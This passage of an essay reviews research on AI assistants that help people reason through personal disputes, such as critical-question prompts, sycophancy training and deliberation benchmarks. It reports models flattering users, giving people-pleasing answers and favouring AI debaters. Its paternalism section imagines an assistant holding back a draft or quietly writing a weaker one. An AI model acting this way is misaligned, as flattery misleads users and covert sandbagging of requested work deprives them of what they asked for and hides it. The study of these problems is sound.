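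Musi and colleagues find a fault in ChatGPT's responses at each stage of a critical discussion. In the confrontation stage, it didn't question the child's position. In the opening stage, it didn't ask why the child wanted the phone. It argued only one side, and its conclusion was fixed from the start. The researchers don't claim that this one exchange is typical of all models.

Their alternative is a set of four "parrots" that each challenge the user in a different way. The name plays on "stochastic parrots", a critical term for language models.

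| Parrot | What it does | What it might say to Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Socratic | Questions starting points and beliefs | Why should you both choose whatever earns more? |
| Cynical | Rebuts standpoints and arguments | You won't earn 4.5% on money that you spend on a flat. |
| Eclectic | Offers alternatives | Could Ben buy your half? |
| Aristotelian | Points out weak reasoning and fallacies | You're assuming that Ben sees the house as an investment. |

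One short prompt produces all four parrots. It instructs the model to ask questions that reveal the user's position, keep too many parrots from speaking at once, and let the user end the conversation at any time. In the sample conversations, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.7 Sonnet used all four parrots, while Llama 3.1 used only two.

In one of the samples, when the child says that all their friends have new phones, GPT-4 Turbo's Eclectic parrot suggests looking for educational benefits, because these might make a stronger case to the parents. This is good coaching, but it helps the child swap a real reason for a more respectable one. The parents might then discuss homework when the child is worried about being left out. An assistant should help Anna express the reasons she has before it offers her new ones.

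Musi and colleagues' position paper includes no user evaluation. *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law* (Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegień, 2026) comes closest to testing the idea, using the parrots' prompt on yes-or-no questions about law and logic. A model called Alex took the user's place, gave an answer and could revise it after hearing the parrots' objections. Across 1,250 questions, average scores for the parrots, two other multi-agent designs and a single model differed by no more than 1.5 points. Where the parrots' version and the single model disagreed, the parrots' version was right 42.6% of the time and the single model 57.4%. The objections showed no sign of improving accuracy, but Alex isn't a person, and the parrots are meant to improve people's reasoning.

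### A discussion tool with a moderator

*ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026) describes a working tool that draws on pragma-dialectics. A user discusses a topic with two language models while a third moderates, choosing who speaks next and asking for vague terms to be clarified. A fourth model keeps a side panel with a summary, points of agreement, open questions and a map of the arguments. This panel is close to what Anna and Ben would need if they used an assistant together.

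All twelve people who tried the tool agreed that it was easy to use and helped them consider several perspectives, and eleven said they would like to use something like it again. This shows that people can use the tool, but nobody compared it with an ordinary chatbot or checked whether users reasoned better. The suggested topics, such as whether students should use AI for schoolwork, were also much less personal than a family dispute.

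The tool's moderator struggled to follow all the turn-taking rules, so Turkstra and colleagues put some of them into ordinary code. A developer could also use code to enforce a limit on questions. User feedback suggested that the models sometimes gave people-pleasing answers or disagreed only superficially. Despite instructions to flag fallacies, the models tended to steer the conversation elsewhere when someone committed one. That may be tactful in a discussion, but an assistant drafting Anna's message should tell her plainly what the problem is.

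Turkstra and colleagues say their prompts only "loosely reflect" argumentation theory, and that the tool may overwhelm people who want quick advice. Designers have also paid little attention to quarrels. *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* lists eleven dialogue types in a table and cites an example of every type except eristic dialogue, or quarrelling.

### Asking better questions

Both designs depend on good questions. Argumentation theorists have listed critical questions for each common type of argument, called an argumentation scheme. If Anna cites a letting agent who says the house would be hard to let, she is arguing from expert opinion. Ben could ask whether the agent has seen the house, what exactly the agent said and whether the agent would earn a fee from selling it.

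In *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025) tested whether language models can write such questions. They collected 220 passages from political debates and online discussions, and nearly 5,000 questions about them. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled a question useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the passage. Eleven models wrote three questions for each of 34 test passages. On average across three automatic scoring methods, between 42% and 57% of each model's questions were rated useful. This is probably an underestimate because the scoring missed some good questions.

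Bad questions were too general, introduced ideas that weren't in the passage or rested on faulty reasoning. Some models also relied on templates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the highest average score, often asked what evidence supported a claim. Anna could reasonably ask Ben that once, but he would soon tire of hearing it.

*Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which the best of 13 teams scored 67.6%. That team had GPT-4o write eight questions about each passage, half of them based on argumentation schemes, and then had it choose three. The schemes made the questions more useful but less varied. Another team found that models tended to fail on emotional or subjective passages, so they may also struggle with texts between siblings. Newer models would probably score higher, but a question that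 undermines an argument may still not help two people understand each other.

An assistant should usually ask Anna only one question. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) describes a tutor for student essays that generates a pool of questions and selects one. It prioritizes questions about a weakness in the essay, then those the student can answer without research, then those of a suitable scope. The same order would work for Anna. "What did Ben say when you mentioned the deposit?" is a better question than "What do you owe your family?" because it addresses a real gap and is narrow enough to answer quickly.

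### Training the behaviour

A developer could start by writing the procedure into the assistant's instructions, as Musi and colleagues did with their parrots. To make the behaviour more reliable, the developer could also train the model on the written principles. In one common method, the model drafts an answer, criticises it against the principles and rewrites it. The developer then trains the model on the rewritten answers.

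Training on example answers is another option, but the quality of the examples matters. Examples of warm, encouraging advice could teach a model to flatter people before anyone has rated its answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracked a small model, SmolLM3, through its training by testing it on posts by people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. By one measure, the model validated the poster in 4.7% of cases before it was trained on example answers and in 62.0% afterwards. This complicates the usual explanation that sycophancy comes from people's preference for agreement.

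Good examples may not be enough either. *IntelliAsk* (2026) reports that training on examples did not improve a model's critical questions about research, so the researchers built a reward model from people's judgments of questions and trained on its scores instead. But *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) reports that training on examples that set out the structure of an argument improved models' performance on critical-thinking tasks.

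Training an assistant on user ratings alone would make it less likely to follow the procedure. Anna would probably rate a message before Ben has replied, and Ben wouldn't rate it at all. She may also give a lower rating to a question that makes her stop and think. A developer can counteract this by adding a separate reward for treating the absent person fairly.

In the earlier example, a reward gap of 0.405 made the agreeable answer about 58 times as likely as the other. If the other answer was fairer to Ben and earned an extra 0.6 for that, training with the same penalty weight of 0.1 would instead make it about seven times as likely as the agreeable one:

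*e*^((0.6 − 0.405) ÷ 0.1) ≈ 7

The extra reward must not just count references to the other person, because the model might then learn to add a sentence about Ben's feelings to every letter.

In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin and Fox (2026) trained five models using five separate rewards, including ones for factual correctness and for resisting pressure from the user. This reduced sycophancy in all five models. However, one of the rewards discourages agreement, and an assistant that learns this too strongly might contradict Anna when she is right.

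*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a method in which a model identifies everyone with a stake in a conflict, simulates their views and learns to prefer replies that all of them could accept. On general advice questions, this reduced the average gap between how often models and people endorsed the user from 17.8% to 8.0%. However, the simulated views are still guesses, and some good replies are unacceptable to one side. For example, a tenant who is owed a deposit may need a letter that the landlord will object to.

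### Can models argue well and judge arguments?

People's impressions are a poor test of whether an assistant argues well. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, 13 students and nine systems built from three language models held 192 debates under formal rules. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's main claim or retracting their own. More than 3,000 people also compared excerpts and chose the more persuasive debater.

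The nine AI systems took the top nine places for persuasiveness. Under the formal rules, students took five of the top ten places, including first. The system that people found most persuasive came 13th under those rules, behind the student they found least persuasive, who came 10th.

The formal ranking also has a weakness, because each model decided whether it had conceded. A model that didn't concede when it should have would lose less often. An independent judge could check for this.

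A language model may not be a suitable judge. De Wynter and Yuan had five professional annotators assess 51 debates and compared their judgments with those of four models. Corrected for chance, the models' agreement with people ranged from 0 to about 0.6, depending on the model and the question. The models chose the second debater, which was a language model, as the winner 62% of the time, compared with 37% for people. They were also less consistent than people, choosing the debater whose arguments they had scored higher 55% of the time, compared with 73%.

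Those models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may be much better at judging. The annotators' agreement with each other about who had won was only 0.41, so their judgments were an unreliable standard too. A developer should still compare a model's judgments with people's before using it to grade an assistant.

### Comparing AI conversations with deliberative polls

The comparison between polls and an AI experiment in *DeliberationBench* could also be used to test how an assistant affects people's opinions. In the polls, a random sample of citizens read balanced material, discussed it in small groups and questioned experts who disagreed with each other. In the AI experiment, about three-quarters of participants discussed a policy topic with one of six models, and the rest talked to a model about travel, as a control.

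Across 65 proposals, average opinion tended to shift in the same direction after conversations with a model as it had in the polls. But the partisan gap, which shrank by 0.31 points in the polls, did not change detectably after the AI conversations (+0.03). Opinions also became slightly more spread out after the AI conversations, though not detectably more than in the control group.

The researchers suggest that sycophancy could explain the difference, but they didn't test this. The setting could also matter, because people in the polls met opponents while the others talked alone with a model. To find out, researchers could repeat the experiment with an assistant that presents the other side's case and asks what would change the user's mind.

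Developers shouldn't train the assistant to match the polls, however, and the researchers advise against using the benchmark as a target. A model might reach the same average opinion in a much worse way. Developers couldn't detect this from user ratings, since people rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most qualities, yet all six changed opinions by similar amounts.

### Telling success from politeness

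An assistant could make Anna's messages kinder without helping her and Ben understand each other. To check for this, researchers could randomly assign pairs of people in real disputes to an ordinary assistant, one that only makes messages more polite, or one that follows the whole procedure. If the last two helped people understand each other equally well, the extra steps would waste people's time.

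The researchers would need measures that politeness alone is unlikely to improve:

| Question | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Does Anna understand Ben's view? | She writes it down, and Ben rates how accurate it is. |
| Did Ben get a reason that he could answer? | Independent readers check whether his reply addresses one of her reasons. |
| Did new considerations come up? | Readers count the distinct reasons in the exchange. |
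| Do they know each other's cruxes? | Each predicts what the other would decide if a disputed fact turned out to be true, and the other gives the real answer. |
| Did they get closer to the truth? | They answer a factual question before and after, such as what similar houses rent for. |
| Does the assistant treat both sides alike? | It receives the same dispute from each side, and readers compare its replies. |
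| Did the result last? | Three months later, each says privately whether they still accept it. |

Researchers have already used versions of some of these tests. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) counted distinct arguments in groups with and without a bot. In its second study, groups whose members knew they had an AI moderator raised about 8% more distinct arguments than groups without one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* includes a test that presents 1,591 conflicts from both sides and records how often a model tells both people they aren't at fault.

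Cheng and colleagues had a model label whether replies prompted users to consider the other person's perspective, and its labels matched those of two expert annotators 85% and 94% of the time. This test is easy to run on a large scale, but a reply could pass with a stock phrase such as "try to see it from his side". The test is therefore better for detecting assistants that ignore Ben than for showing that Anna understands him.

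The experiment would need nearly 400 pairs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of pairs who still accept the result. Researchers should also record how long people spend and how many give up, because a procedure that works only for patient people won't help many of those who need it.

### Is this paternalistic?

Several of these designs come from education, where people are trying to learn, but Anna only asked for a message. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) describes an assistant that presses students for evidence, raises counter-arguments they have missed and won't make the decision for them. That makes sense in a lesson on climate change, but it could be maddening for someone trying to write to her brother before work.

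Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good, and not every step does that. When the assistant refuses to invent a quotation from a letting agent, it is protecting Ben. Asking Anna to reconsider her reasons is mostly for her own benefit, so the charge of paternalism is stronger there. The best reply is that she can ignore the question, because she already has a message to send.

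That reply works only if the question is easy to ignore. If the assistant held back the draft until she answered, or quietly wrote a weaker one, it would be managing her rather than advising her. Many people never change default settings, so a developer who makes every assistant ask about the other side influences many family arguments. Some families would rather leave a decision to the eldest or avoid open disagreement, and an assistant shouldn't treat these preferences as failures to hold a proper discussion.

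Defenders of the procedure might say that people don't always like what helps them. *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (2025) compared two assistants for instructors who wanted to improve their teaching, one that asked questions and one that mostly gave explanations. Only 39% of instructors gave the same answer when asked which they preferred and which had taught them more. But the instructors judged their own learning rather than being tested on it. They also typically sent six more messages to the assistant that asked questions, and saving time is a good reason to prefer the other one.

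A better solution is to let people choose in advance. Anna could turn on a setting that has the assistant challenge her before she sends an angry message. She could still override it by asking for just the text. If most users did that every time, the developer should treat that as evidence that the default is too demanding.
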